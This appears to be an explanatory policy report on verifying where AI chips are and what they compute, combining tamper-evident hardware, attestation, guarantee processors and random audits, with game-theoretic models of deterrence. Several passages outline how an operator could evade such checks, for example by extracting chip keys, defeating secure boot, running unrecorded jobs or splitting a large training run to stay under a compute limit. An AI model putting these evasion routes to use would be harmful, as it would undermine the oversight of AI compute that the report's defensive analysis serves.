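# Verifying distributed AI compute with tamper-resistant hardware and random audits

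## What is verified, and why the aim is deterrence

Compute verification means checking claims about how many AI chips someone holds, where the chips are, and what work they have done. A government may want to check that companies at home follow its rules, or that other governments keep to agreed limits. In both cases, the chips are in someone else's building. One approach combines hardware that is hard to tamper with and random checks that make tampering risky.

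An AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU, is a processor built for data centres and used in large numbers to train or run AI models. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) distinguishes these chips from gaming graphics cards by how fast they exchange data with one another. This speed matters because a large model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, do not fit into one chip's memory, so hundreds or thousands of chips have to work on them together. Several chips sit in a server, a removable metal case mounted in a rack. A data centre is a building full of these racks, with their power supply, cooling and cabling. One with 10,000 H100-class chips draws roughly 10 megawatts.

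"Distributed" here means that the chips are spread over many sites, owners and countries, not that one model is trained across several places. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses counts by the research organisation Epoch AI to put the worldwide total at about 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of them to an owning company. It attributed 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China and the rest to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. The facilities that Epoch AI has identified house just 15% of the total, about 3 million chips, though it looked only for large sites and a wider search would find more.

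The calculations from here on use one invented case. An *operator*, the company or state body that holds the chips, has 100,000 of them at 40 sites in several countries. A *verifier*, which may be a government or an international body, needs to know whether the operator follows the rules. An *auditor*, official or private, does the checks for the verifier. The average site holds 2,500 chips and draws perhaps 2.5 megawatts. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts, so they may miss a site this small. Inspecting every chip is also impractical. Shavit assumes that one inspector could verify at least 1,000 chips a year, so checking all of this operator's chips every year might take up to 100 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites across the world, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

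### Two claims

The verifier may want to check two separate claims. The first is that the chips are where they should be and held by the party that should have them. The second is that the chips computed what the operator declared.

An operator's claim about where its chips are can be true while its claim about what they compute is false, and vice versa. The operator could leave all 100,000 chips in their racks and train a forbidden model on them. A visitor to the site would notice nothing because, as Shavit points out, harmful and beneficial training need the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. The operator could also sell 5,000 chips to a forbidden buyer while the remaining 95,000 do exactly the work it declared. Checking a chip's serial number and inspecting the machine can largely settle where the chip is, but verifying what it computed requires a record made while it was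 working, such as the occasional snapshots of a model's weights that Shavit wants chips to save.

Others have divided the problem similarly. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, distinguish end-location, end-user and end-use checks; location and user together make up the first claim, and use is the second. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, ask whether declared uses of compute are as described and whether there are any undeclared ones. Their second question includds undeclared data centres. A verifier that selects chips to check from a *register*, the list of chips, owners and sites, cannot select a chip that was never on it. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of verification to fail as the amount of compute needed for a violation shrinks.

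Both claims also depend on the hardware being sound. A serial number proves little if someone has stuck it on a dummy, and neither does a log if someone has altered the software that writes it. Prosecutors in a 2026 US smuggling case allege that men linked to the server maker Super Micro put serial numbers on dummies. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) therefore proposes that verifiers check the number and location of chips and also their integrity, meaning that the chips still have the features they are supposed to have.

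### Hardware terms and random audits

*Tamper-resistant* is the general term for a device built to be difficult or expensive to interfere with. One example is a server cast in hard resin, which a technician would have to grind away to reach the chip.

A *tamper-evident* device is built so that interference leaves a trace an inspection can find. The IAEA's seals on containers of nuclear material are tamper-evident. If a seal is intact, the inspector can rely on the last count without opening the container.

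A *tamper-responding* device erases its keys or disables itself when someone interferes with it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposed design in which a guard processor shares a sealed enclosure with the AI chip. An intrusion would wipe the stored secrets and could blow microscopic fuses, permanently disabling the chip.

An *attestation* is a signed statement by a device about its identity or the software it runs. An H100 can sign one with cryptographic keys that Nvidia fuses into the chip at manufacture. Others can then check the signature remotely to confirm that the chip started up with approved firmware, the low-level software that controls it.

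In a *random audit*, the verifier picks items to check at random, so the operator cannot know in advance which ones it must show. For example, the verifier might draw 200 serial numbers from the 100,000 on the register and require the operator to produce those chips within a few days.

Policy papers often overstate the hardware's security by calling it "tamper-proof". An operator owns its chips, keeps them on its own premises and can work on them for as long as it likes. Shavit reports a general understanding among hardware security specialists that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can undermine both its attestation and the mechanism that restricts it to approved firmware. Nvidia designed the present features to protect cloud customers who share a machine from one another, not to stop an operator from attacking its own chips. Ansari, drawing on an analysis by the research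 institute RAND, notes that these features do not protect the working of the chip itself against physical attack. If a verifier relied on attestation alone, an operator that had extracted the keys could spend years sending false attestations that the verifier would accept.

Audits alone have different weaknesses. The auditor sees only a few hundred chips on one day. An ordinary processor may keep no record of what it computed last month, and a carefully reworked chip may look like any other. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates checking chips for tampering as easy, but only if the chips are tamper-evident to begin with.

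Tamper-resistant hardware and random audits each cover much of what the other lacks. Most attacks on hardware involve physical damage that, in Shavit's judgement, would be nearly impossible to hide from a later inspection, especially in tamper-evident packaging. The hardware therefore only has to make tampering visible, even if it can't resist the operator forever. One altered chip is enough to expose a violation, and a large violation takes many, so the auditor doesn't have to find them all. If the operator tampers with 10,000 of its 100,000 chips to hide a training run, a random sample of 22 chips has about a 90% chance of including at least one of them. The auditor would almost certainly miss five altered chips, but five chips are of little use for training a large model.

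All this assumes that an auditor who holds an altered chip will recognise it. That is a lot to assume, especially if the chip was altered before the operator received it. Ansari considers it implausible that even a state would edit thousands of chips one by one in a laboratory, and regards a back door inserted during design or manufacture as the more serious danger. The auditor would then find no broken seal and, because the whole production run would have the back door, no sound chip in the sample for comparison.

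### From nuclear inspections to export controls

The idea of inspecting a random sample of AI chips goes back to Shavit's paper of March 2023. The paper proposed three measures: chips would log traces of their activity, data centres would keep records against which an inspector could test those logs, and governments would track chips through the supply chain so that nobody could build up a secret stock. Inspectors would then examine enough randomly chosen chips to find at least one that had been used in any large forbidden training run. A month later Baker looked to nuclear arms control for lessons and sketched two kinds of inspection. In one, inspectors name a random set of chips that are supposed to be at a site and check that they are there. In the other, they check that the named chips are unaltered.

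Both authors drew on inspections that states have accepted for decades. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material and the IAEA checks the declarations. Its inspectors measure many containers quickly and roughly to detect large removals from a few of them. They also measure a random sample precisely to detect small removals from many containers. The United States and Russia checked each other's missiles under the START treaties, using serial numbers to make substitution harder.

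Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest versions of these systems, but there were few known attempts at serious cheating, so the systems have had few real tests. Weaker versions did fail. Early IAEA inspections concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed secret ones, and in the early 1990s it emerged that Iraq had used secret facilities to come close to building a bomb. Uranium and plutonium are also unusually easy to track because they are rare and emit radiation. Chips emit no comparable signal, so a verifier has to rely on identifiers, seals and records.

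No international treaty on AI chips has used this idea so far. The first practical setting has been export control. The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips abroad, but once a chip has left the country, its buyer can resell it. Avellar and Grunewald describe on-site inspections in which the inspector compares the serial numbers of a random sample of chips with those reported to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that enforces the controls. The agency has few staff for the number of chips in circulation, so they suggest that accredited private auditors do part of the work, although no accreditation system exists yet. They also think export controls could serve as a trial for methods that later agreements between states could use. The trial would be uneven, because export controls depend heavily on the first claim. Avellar and Grunewald rate several location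 checks as highly effective, but neither of their two checks on use as better than medium.

### Prevention and deterrence

Hardware could in principle go beyond leaving evidence and *prevent* violations, using chips that cannot run forbidden work. In one scheme Ansari describes, a chip drops to 1% of its normal performance unless an authority periodically renews its licence. *Deterrence* leaves violations possible but makes them not worth committing.

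Prevention is more attractive than deterrence if it works, since there is no damage to undo and nobody to punish. But it has to withstand the best attacker with no other safeguard behind it. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, followed by four more years until enough chips have them. Millions of chips are already in use without them. Experts disagree on whether the hardest version can be built at all. Estimates in the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility. Whoever renews the licences can also switch off another country's data centres, which few governments that import their chips will like.

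Hardware meant to deter evasion can meet a lower standard than hardware meant to prevent it. Under Ansari's standard, getting around the mechanism should cost companies and well-resourced private groups more than complying, and an attack by a state should leave evidence that inspectors can find. Avellar and Grunewald likewise consider a check useful if it raises the cost of evasion, even if someone could still evade it. The IAEA has long worked this way. For the most sensitive material at declared sites, it aims for at least a 90% probability of detecting diversion, which leaves some chance of success, and relies on the risk of detection to deter states.

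The approach assumes that the opponent is what Shavit calls a *covert adversary*, a party that will cheat only if it expects to keep looking compliant. A large company with customers, licences and executives who can go to prison plausibly fits this description. No audit rate will deter a government that has decided to break an agreement openly. The operator also must not be able to evade verification by refusing to cooperate, so Shavit treats refusal as an indication of guilt. Similarly, the IAEA may report a state simply because it cannot verify its compliance, though in practice it tends to wait for stronger evidence.

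Timing is the harder problem, because a model trained in breach of the rules still exists after an auditor discovers it. Its owner can copy the weights without leaving a trace and, as Shavit concedes, run the copies on consumer hardware. Detection deters only if the penalty outweighs what the operator has gained by then, or if the check comes before the gain. The IAEA handles this by basing its inspection intervals, typically one, three or twelve months, on how quickly someone could turn the nuclear material into a weapon. For the operator with 100,000 chips, the corresponding quantities are how long a forbidden training run takes, how much the finished model is worth, and the loss the operator expects from cheating, which is the chance of being caught multiplied by the penalty.

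## Setting the detection probability that deters

The detection probability needed to deter a violation depends on what the operator stands to gain and lose. Suppose the operator is considering one violation, such as a forbidden training run. Let G be the operator's gain from the violation, F the penalty if it is caught, and p the probability that the verifier finds the violation within a stated period. Getting past the hardware costs the operator c, whether or not it is caught. Assume for now that the operator also loses G if it is caught.

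The operator keeps G with probability 1 − p, pays F with probability p, and pays c in any case. Its expected profit from cheating is therefore:

(1 − p)G − pF − c

Complying earns it nothing extra, so cheating does not pay once this sum falls below zero. Solving for p gives the condition for deterrence:

p > (G − c) / (G + F)

Suppose an operator would gain $100 million from a violation but lose $200 million if caught. If the hardware costs nothing to defeat, the threshold is 100/300, or one third. If defeating it costs $40 million, the threshold drops to 60/300, or one fifth. At that detection probability, the operator has an 80% chance of gaining $100 million and a 20% chance of losing $200 million. Its expected gain is $40 million, which equals the cost of defeating the hardware.

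Hardware raises c, audits raise p, and the law sets F. Tamper-evident hardware also raises p. The three can partly replace one another. With c at zero, doubling the penalty to 400 also lowers the threshold to one fifth. Further increases achieve less, and reaching one tenth takes a penalty of 900. If c is at least as large as G, the threshold is zero and the verifier needs no audits to prevent the violation.

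One third is a modest target compared with the 90% that the IAEA aims for with the most sensitive material. If the operator altered 10,000 of its 100,000 chips, a random sample of only four would have a 34% chance of including one of them. But p also depends on whether the auditor recognises the altered chip. If auditors overlook half of the altered chips they handle, the same sample gives about 19%. *Global Sampling* (Avenhaus and Canty, 1996) combines all such details into one detection probability for each site or possible route to a violation. The operator picks the route, so the verifier should apply the condition to the route it is least likely to detect.

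The assumption that detection wipes out the gain is doubtful for AI models, because the operator can copy the weights and hide them. If the operator keeps the whole gain, the threshold becomes (G − c)/F. With the first set of numbers, this raises it from one third to one half, and no detection probability deters if the penalty is smaller than the gain. If the operator keeps half of the gain, the threshold is 40%. An audit that interrupts a training run therefore deters more than one that discovers it a year later, even if both lead to the same fine.

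### Crime, taxes and cryptography

The reasoning comes from the economist Gary Becker, who argues in *Crime and Punishment* (1968) that a person commits an offence if its expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. In his model, the offender always receives the proceeds and, if convicted, bears a punishment with monetary value f. Setting f equal to the lost gain plus the penalty, G + F, gives the threshold above for an offender who is indifferent to risk and has no hardware to defeat.

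Becker also considered the cost of deterrence. Raising the probability of conviction takes police officers and courts, whereas a fine costs society almost nothing because it only moves money from one party to another. A verifier could therefore save money by auditing rarely and setting enormous fines, but an operator can't pay more than it owns, and the verifier may hesitate to impose a ruinous penalty based on one failed check.

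In 1972, Allingham and Sandmo applied Becker's reasoning to tax evasion. In their model, a taxpayer decides how much income to hide, given the chance of an audit and the fine. An operator can similarly decide how many chips to cheat with, a choice that the condition for a single violation leaves out.

Shavit took the covert adversary from cryptography, where Aumann and Lindell introduced it for protocols in which parties who don't trust one another compute something together. Preventing all cheating in such a protocol can take a lot of computation. They showed that catching cheaters with a known probability can be enough, provided that the parties care about being caught.

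A covert adversary makes the verifier's job much easier because it has to stay hidden every time it tampers. An open attacker can keep trying until it succeeds once. If each act of tampering carries an independent 10% risk of discovery, an operator that needs ten of them has a 65% chance of being discovered.

### The inspection game

So far p has been fixed, but the verifier also makes choices, and audits cost money. The political scientist George Tsebelis used the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for treating a rational opponent as if it were the weather. In *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis* (Tsebelis, 1989), he instead modelled speeding drivers and the police as players in what is now called an *inspection game*.

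The table applies his model to the verifier and the operator. An audit costs 10 and, for simplicity, always finds a violation in time to prevent the harm. An undiscovered violation costs the verifier 100. The operator's gain and penalty are 100 and 200, as before, and the hardware costs nothing to defeat. Each cell lists the verifier's payoff first.

| | Operator complies | Operator cheats |
|---|---|---|
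| **Verifier audits** | −10, 0 | −10, −200 |
| **Verifier does not audit** | 0, 0 | −100, 100 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the verifier always audits, the operator complies, so the verifier could save money by stopping. Once it stops, the operator starts cheating, and the verifier has a reason to audit again. In the only equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that neither side wants to change, both sides choose at random.

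In equilibrium, each side's probability must leave the other indifferent between its two options. The verifier audits with probability one third, so that the operator's two-thirds chance of gaining 100 by cheating balances a one-third chance of losing 200. The operator cheats with probability one tenth, so that the verifier loses an average of 10 whether or not it audits.

If the penalty doubles to 400, the operator is indifferent at an audit rate of one fifth, so the verifier audits less. The rate of cheating is still one tenth, because it depends only on the verifier's payoffs, which haven't changed. This is Tsebelis's result that a higher penalty reduces enforcement without changing the number of violations. He accepts that drivers may slow down at first, but the police then notice and patrol less, and drivers speed up again.

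Likewise, if the operator has to spend 40 to defeat the hardware, the audit rate again drops to one fifth and cheating stays at one tenth. But if better seals halve the cost of an audit to 5, auditing becomes worthwhile at half the previous rate of cheating, so cheating falls to one twentieth. For a verifier that decides each time whether an audit is worth the money, hardware that is quick to inspect may therefore be a better investment than hardware that is slightly harder to break.

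In an exchange published by Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis (1990), Bianco objected to Tsebelis's result on the grounds that the players meet repeatedly, not just once, and Ordeshook on the grounds that a game between two players is too simple. Weissing and Ostrom (1991) found that the result holds in only some cases. Tsebelis (1993) obtained it again in two other models, one in which neither side fully knows the other's payoffs and one with more than two strategies.

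The repeated-game objection has some merit here, because a verifier and a large operator would deal with each other for years and the verifier would have a reputation to protect. But the incentive Tsebelis describes still exists, since after five years of clean audits a finance ministry will ask why it is still paying for them.

### Announcing an audit rate and keeping to it

The outcome changes if the verifier can commit to an audit rate. If it announces a 35% probability of auditing and the operator believes it, cheating has an expected value of −5, so the operator complies. The verifier then spends an average of 3.5 on audits. Without commitment, it lost an average of 10, partly on audits and partly on violations it missed. The audit rate is almost the same as before, but commitment eliminates cheating because the operator can no longer hope that the verifier will relax.

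Maschler worked this out in 1966, and game theorists call it *inspector leadership*. In *Inspection Games*, a survey of the field, Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995) conclude that the idea applies naturally to inspections. One reason, given by von Stengel (2014) in *Recursive Inspection Games*, is that only the inspector can lead, since the other side is obliged to obey the rules and can hardly announce how often it will break them. Even when tests can raise false alarms, Avenhaus and Okada (1992) find in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* that announcing the procedures in advance leads to compliance under reasonable assumptions.

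If the verifier can commit to an audit rate, penalties and hardware become useful again. A penalty of 400, or a hardware cost of 40, lets the verifier announce a rate just above one fifth instead of one third. The operator complies at either rate, so the verifier can run 40% fewer audits.

The verifier's promise to audit is hard to keep because, once the operator complies, every audit is a waste of money from the verifier's point of view. In *Inspector Leadership*, another chapter of their 1996 book, Avenhaus and Canty observe that inspected parties comply in the vast majority of cases, so auditors must expect to find nothing nearly all the time. The verifier therefore needs to make it hard for itself to back out. Von Stengel imagines a "roulette wheel" that decides whether to inspect with a probability that others can verify. For AI chips, the verifier could use a public random draw, fix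 the audit budget several years ahead, and publish the number of audits carried out. It would announce the audit rate but not which chips or sites come next.

A fixed quota of inspections is a poor way to keep the promise. In von Stengel's model, the inspector has fewer inspections than periods, and the inspected party knows how many are left. If the inspector commits to an announced strategy, the inspected party complies while any inspections remain. Once they run out, it cheats in every remaining period in which it would gain by cheating.

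If the verifier has one visit for two half-years, and the gain and penalty are the same as before, von Stengel's formula has it inspect in the first half-year with probability one quarter and otherwise save the visit for the second. The operator can wait to see whether the visit comes in the first half. With probability one quarter it does, and the operator can then cheat in the second half without risk of inspection, so its expected gain is 25. If the verifier instead makes an independent draw each half-year, with a chance of just over one third of a visit, the operator expects to lose by cheating in either half. The verifier then makes only about two thirds of a visit per year on average, but it must keep some money in reserve because about one year in nine will bring two visits.

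*Commitment versus flexibility in enforcement games* (2012) compares an enforcer that announces its strategy first with one that waits and adjusts its effort to the actual level of violations, and concludes that announcing first is not always better. Waiting makes sense for a police force that can see how many people are speeding, but it is less useful against a covert adversary, because the verifier doesn't know the level of violations until it has done the audits. A sensible compromise would be to announce a minimum audit rate and reserve the right to exceed it when there are grounds for suspicion.

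### Evidence from crime and taxes

Nobody has audited AI chips on a large scale for long enough to show whether operators respond to p and F as the model predicts, so the evidence comes from other offenders. Becker cites two early studies, by Smigel and Ehrlich, that compared American states on seven serious crimes recorded by the FBI. Crime was lower where conviction was more likely and where punishment was heavier, and the likelihood of conviction usually had the larger effect. These comparisons can't establish causation, because states differ in many other ways and a crime wave can overload the courts and lower the conviction rate.

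Later research supports this. In *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed several decades of studies and concluded that the certainty of being caught deters more effectively than the severity of the punishment.

Becker's explanation was that offenders like risk. If an offender is indifferent to risk, a 10% increase in the probability of conviction deters as much as a 10% increase in the punishment. An offender who likes risk reacts more to the probability, and one who dislikes it reacts more to the punishment. On this view, a cautious company with shareholders and lenders might fear a large fine more than frequent audits.

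A simpler explanation also applies, at least for violations whose proceeds the authorities can take away. An operator that is caught loses its gain and also pays the penalty. Doubling the detection probability p doubles the expected loss from both, while doubling the penalty F doubles only the expected penalty. If p is one sixth, the gain is 100 and the penalty is 200, cheating has an expected value of 50 to the operator. Doubling p reduces this to zero, while doubling F reduces it to about 17.

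*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven et al., 2011) reports the best test of audit risk itself, a field experiment on more than 40,000 people who filed income tax returns in Denmark. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. The following year, it sent letters to randomly chosen people in both groups, threatening some with a guaranteed audit and others with a 50% chance of one.

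Both the earlier audits and the letters led people to report more of the income they declared themselves. Neither affected income that employers or banks had already reported to the authority, where the audits had found almost no evasion. The researchers assigned the audits and letters at random, so they could rule out that honest people had received more of them.

The Danish tax experiment supports the model in two ways. People responded to a stated audit probability, as they must for a published audit rate to deter evasion. Evasion was also rare where a third party had already reported the income, since a false return would then be easy to spot. Similarly, a false declaration by a chip operator is easier to detect if the chip's manufacturer and the data centre's landlord have filed their own records. But a chip operator, unlike an employee hiding freelance income, may have a laboratory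 in which to practise defeating the audit.

### What the operator believes, gains and pays

Deterrence depends on the operator's estimate of p, which may differ from the verifier's. An operator that has gone years without an audit may stop believing the published audit rate. It can also buy the same chips, seals and sensors, rehearse an attack on them in private, and use only a method that has worked repeatedly. The verifier might then put the chance of discovering the violation at 40% while the operator, with good reason, puts it at 10%. Publishing the audit rate can't close that gap, but changing the tests without notice might, because the operator would no longer know what to rehearse against.

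G is harder to estimate than p. In his foreword to *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020), Akira Okada explains that an inspector trying to find violations as quickly as possible needs only technical data, such as how reliable its tests are, but one trying to deter them also needs to know what the other side values, which is a political judgement. The value of a forbidden AI model may be uncertain even to the operator that trains it.

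With a penalty of 200 and no hardware cost, the threshold detection probability is one third for a gain of 100 and two thirds for a gain of 400. A verifier that estimated the gain at 100 when it was actually 400 would therefore audit at half the rate needed to deter cheating.

One way around the problem is to tie the penalty to the gain, as von Stengel's model does by setting the penalty at b times the reward from a successful violation. If the hardware costs nothing to defeat, G cancels out and the threshold is 1/(1 + b). A penalty of twice the gain then requires a detection probability above one third, however large the gain is. Someone still has to put a value on the gain, but only after a violation, when the operator's records are available.

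The condition also assumes that a penalty follows detection. If only half of detected violations are penalized and the rest are just stopped, the expected penalty falls from 200 to 100 and the threshold rises from one third to one half. If none are penalized, the operator loses nothing by trying, and only certain detection would deter it.

A verifier may hold back from punishing an operator because it doubts its own evidence. Broken seals and failed checks can have innocent causes, so a cheating operator can blame a malfunction. But if the verifier punishes every failed check, false alarms will harm both sides and make compliance less attractive. If a compliant operator has a 5% chance of wrongly receiving the penalty of 200, it loses an average of 10 by complying. Cheating is then the better choice whenever its average outcome is better than a loss of 10, so the detection probability needed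 to deter cheating rises from 33% to 37%. The verifier needs a way to investigate failed checks before it punishes anyone.

### States that want the advantage

Companies answer to a government that can fine them, close them down or prosecute their executives. Shavit distinguishes this domestic case from the international one, where the verifier is another government or an international body and has no such powers. A state mostly stands to lose the agreement itself. Russia accepted the START inspections because it could then be certain that the United States was keeping to the same limits. If one side is caught cheating, both lose that certainty, and the cheat may also face sanctions.

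This may not be enough to deter a government that expects a forbidden model to give it a lasting military lead, because it may value that lead more than it fears any response from other countries. With a gain of 2,000, a penalty of 200 and no hardware cost, the detection probability would have to exceed 91%, even if detection destroyed the whole advantage. If the government could keep a tenth of the advantage after detection, no detection probability would be high enough.

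The usual reply is that detection is still valuable as a warning. Under the IAEA's 1972 rules, inspections are meant to deter states "by the risk of early detection", which Avenhaus and Krieger take to mean that inspectors should discover a violation as early and with as high a probability as possible. Other governments that learn of a forbidden training run in its second month can protest, impose sanctions, cut off the supply of chips or resume work they had suspended. Some of these responses also reduce what the violator gains, because a lead is worth less if rivals start competing before the violator has established it. Early detection can therefore restore some deterrence even where the formal penalty is far too small to deter on its own.

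A verifier that wants early warning should judge its audits by how soon they would discover a violation. Suppose that a forbidden run takes six months and that the verifier has an independent 20% chance of finding it each month. The verifier then has a 74% chance of finding the run before it ends. But if other governments need four months to respond effectively, the verifier must find the run in the first two months, and its chance of doing so is 36%.

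## Choosing the tamper-resistant hardware

The condition for deterrence treated c, the cost of getting past the hardware, as a single sum. It actually has two parts. The operator pays once to find a weakness and work out how to exploit it (K), and then pays again for each chip it tampers with (k). Tampering with n chips therefore costs:

c = K + kn

Suppose one attack costs $10 million to develop and $100 per chip to carry out, while another needs no development but takes $5,000 of laboratory work per chip. For 1,000 chips, the first attack costs $10.1 million and the second $5 million. For 10,000 chips, the first costs $11 million and the second $50 million. Hardware that is expensive to attack on each chip therefore protects better against large violations. It also helps the auditor, because physical work on 10,000 chips may leave traces on all of them, whereas an attack through a flaw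 in shared software may leave none.

### Seals and enclosures around existing servers

Seals don't require any special features in the chip. An auditor inspects a server, closes it, attaches a seal with a pattern that is hard to copy, and records the pattern. At the next visit, the auditor compares the seal with the record. If they match, probably nobody has reached the chips since the last visit. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest borrowing both seals and round-the-clock cameras from nuclear monitoring, and note that data centres usually have cameras already.

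A seal provides no evidence of what the chips inside have computed. Some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated, but Petrie and Aarne think an operator would struggle to do this unnoticed on a large share of the chips in a data centre. The operator has to learn how to defeat a seal only once, but someone still has to open each server and restore its seal in view of the cameras.

An enclosure surrounds the hardware and can contain sensors. In one tamper-responding design, a conducting mesh runs through the walls and a circuit constantly measures the mesh's electrical properties. Drilling through the wall changes the reading, and the circuit then erases the keys or destroys the chip, for example by discharging a capacitor into it. A battery keeps the sensors running when the power is off. Each device can also send a regular "all OK" signal, so the verifier can investigate any device that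 stops sending it.

A tamper-evident enclosure is enough for a verifier that only wants to know what has happened. To stop future violations as well, the verifier needs a tamper-responding enclosure, because an operator willing to cheat openly could break a tamper-evident one and carry on. But a tamper-responding enclosure makes false alarms more expensive. If one chip in a thousand had a false alarm each year, an operator with 100,000 chips would lose 100 of them a year, worth $3 million at $30,000 each. The operator could also cite those false alarms when explaining a real break-in.

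An enclosure can hold one chip, a server, a rack or a whole data centre. Larger enclosures are quicker to design because they don't have to fit closely around a particular chip, but each break-in gives access to more chips. An Nvidia NVL72 rack holds 72 chips, so to alter 10,000 of 100,000 chips, the operator would have to open 10,000 single-chip enclosures but only 139 racks. Either way, about a tenth of the enclosures have been opened, so a random sample of 22 has about a 90% chance of including an opened one. Small enclosures therefore make the operator's work much harder without requiring a larger sample.

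Repairs complicate the use of tamper-resistant enclosures. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, it had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and it attributed 78% of the unexpected ones to hardware problems. At the same rate per chip, 100,000 chips would produce about 54 interruptions a day. Not all of them would require opening a server, but an auditor could hardly attend every one that did. The operator could put spare chips in each enclosure so that it keeps working after a few failures, or agree on repair procedures that leave a record.

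Heat is another difficulty, since a single Nvidia B200 chip gives off up to 1,200 watts. An enclosure has to let this heat out without letting tools in. Petrie and Aarne suggest blowing air through a metallized foam with no straight path through it, or keeping the liquid coolant in a closed loop and transferring its heat at the enclosure wall.

Tamper-responding enclosures have protected small cryptographic processors for decades. In April 2025, four products from IBM and Private Machines held the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for such devices, and nobody had publicly broken them. It is unclear how well they would resist attacks by a state, and their designs would have to change to accommodate the size and heat of AI chips.

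### Device identity

An intact enclosure is of limited use if the auditor can't tell which chip is inside. A secret key inside the chip is harder to move to a dummy than a serial number is. The manufacturer writes a different key into each chip and gives the verifier the matching public key. To identify a chip, the verifier sends it a random number, which the chip signs with its secret key. The verifier then checks the signature with the public key. The number is new each time, so an old answer can't be reused.

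If the operator copies the key, any computer can use it to give the right answers, and the verifier won't notice. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* identifies this as the main security problem for remote location checks. It is unclear how well Nvidia has protected the keys in its H100s.

A *physical unclonable function* derives the key from tiny manufacturing differences that even the manufacturer can't reproduce. One common type uses memory cells, which settle into a characteristic pattern of ones and zeros when the power comes on. A circuit reads the pattern, corrects small errors and converts it into a key. The key doesn't exist while the chip is off, so nobody can obtain it by scanning the chip then, but a capable attacker can look for it during the brief time the chip is using it.

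The same principle can protect an enclosure. Petrie and Aarne describe a design that derives the device's key from the electrical properties of a mesh in the enclosure wall. Cutting the wall changes those properties, so the device can no longer produce its key or sign anything. A valid signature is therefore evidence that the enclosure is intact, and the verifier can check it remotely. The design needs no battery, but producing the key may take seconds. That is too slow to stop some attacks, so the enclosure may also need active sensors.

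An operator normally has to extract keys chip by chip, since each chip has its own. This changes if the designer also wants tampering to disable the chip, because the key then has to unlock something the chip can't run without, such as its firmware. Many chips run the same firmware, so the operator needs only one unlocked copy for all of them, and a single rogue employee at the manufacturer could leak it.

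Nobody can add a physical unclonable function to the silicon of a finished chip, but an enclosure fitted later could contain one. Ansari notes that the security and feasibility of using these functions to identify chips still need research.

### Attestation in current data-centre chips

An H100's attestation is a signed report that proves the chip's identity and describes the firmware it has loaded. Attestation depends on *secure boot*, in which the chip checks Nvidia's signature on the firmware at startup and runs the firmware only if the signature is valid. Chips that already have these features need no extra hardware.

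Approved firmware can still run a forbidden training job, so the verifier also needs evidence about the job. Two companies, EQTY Lab and Mithril Security, are working on ways to provide it. In EQTY Lab's approach, keys in the server's main processor and the AI chip sign a record of the software at startup, and a temporary key then signs the code and data that the operator loads. An auditor with detailed logs can use these signatures to check how the operator trained a model.

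The operator can avoid leaving such a record without tampering with anything. It can run the forbidden job without the recording software and show the auditor only the recorded jobs. The auditor therefore has to account for the rest of the chip's time.

Clumsy tampering with the firmware will stop the chip from starting or produce an invalid report, but if the operator has extracted the key or defeated secure boot, the report looks normal. Baker and colleagues therefore require secure boot to be at least tamper-evident, with random inspections unless it is also tamper-proof. An auditor can trust the report only as far as those inspections would reveal an attack on the chip.

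Extracting keys takes work on every chip, but a firmware flaw may affect all chips of the same model, so most of the work of exploiting it only has to be done once. The manufacturer can often fix firmware flaws with an update, but not flaws in the silicon. As of April 2025, Nvidia's version of the technology did not yet support jobs spread over several servers, which is how companies train large models.

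Petrie and Aarne think attestation may be secure enough for domestic regulation, because a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat it. For verification between states, they see it as a stopgap while more trusted hardware is under development, preferably combined with tamper-evident packaging and intelligence work.

### A guarantee processor beside the chip

Checking an AI chip with its own security features requires trusting the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne et al., 2025) proposes using a separate device for the checks, an approach called FlexHEG. Each AI chip, or several together, would sit in a secure enclosure with a *guarantee processor*, a small computer that all data and instructions pass through on their way in or out.

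The guarantee processor records information about this traffic and checks it against a rule, such as a limit on the computation used to train one model. If the job complies, the processor signs a certificate with a key kept inside the enclosure. The operator passes the certificate to the verifier, which learns that the training stayed within the limit but not how the operator designed the model.

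Counting the computation is complicated because thousands of chips exchange results. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If each chip kept only a running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, although the two chips performed only 3,000 operations. In Petrie and Aarne's design, each guarantee processor keeps a separate count for every chip that has contributed and sends the list with the data. With 100,000 chips, the list would take up about 3 megabytes, which is little compared with the gigabytes the chips usually exchange.

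An operator could also split a large run into smaller ones by saving a partly trained model and loading it later as if it were ordinary data. One countermeasure is to admit large amounts of outside data only if an auditor has vouched for its origin or it is at least three months old. With a limit of 10^26 operations per run, reaching 10^27 would then take at least 30 months.

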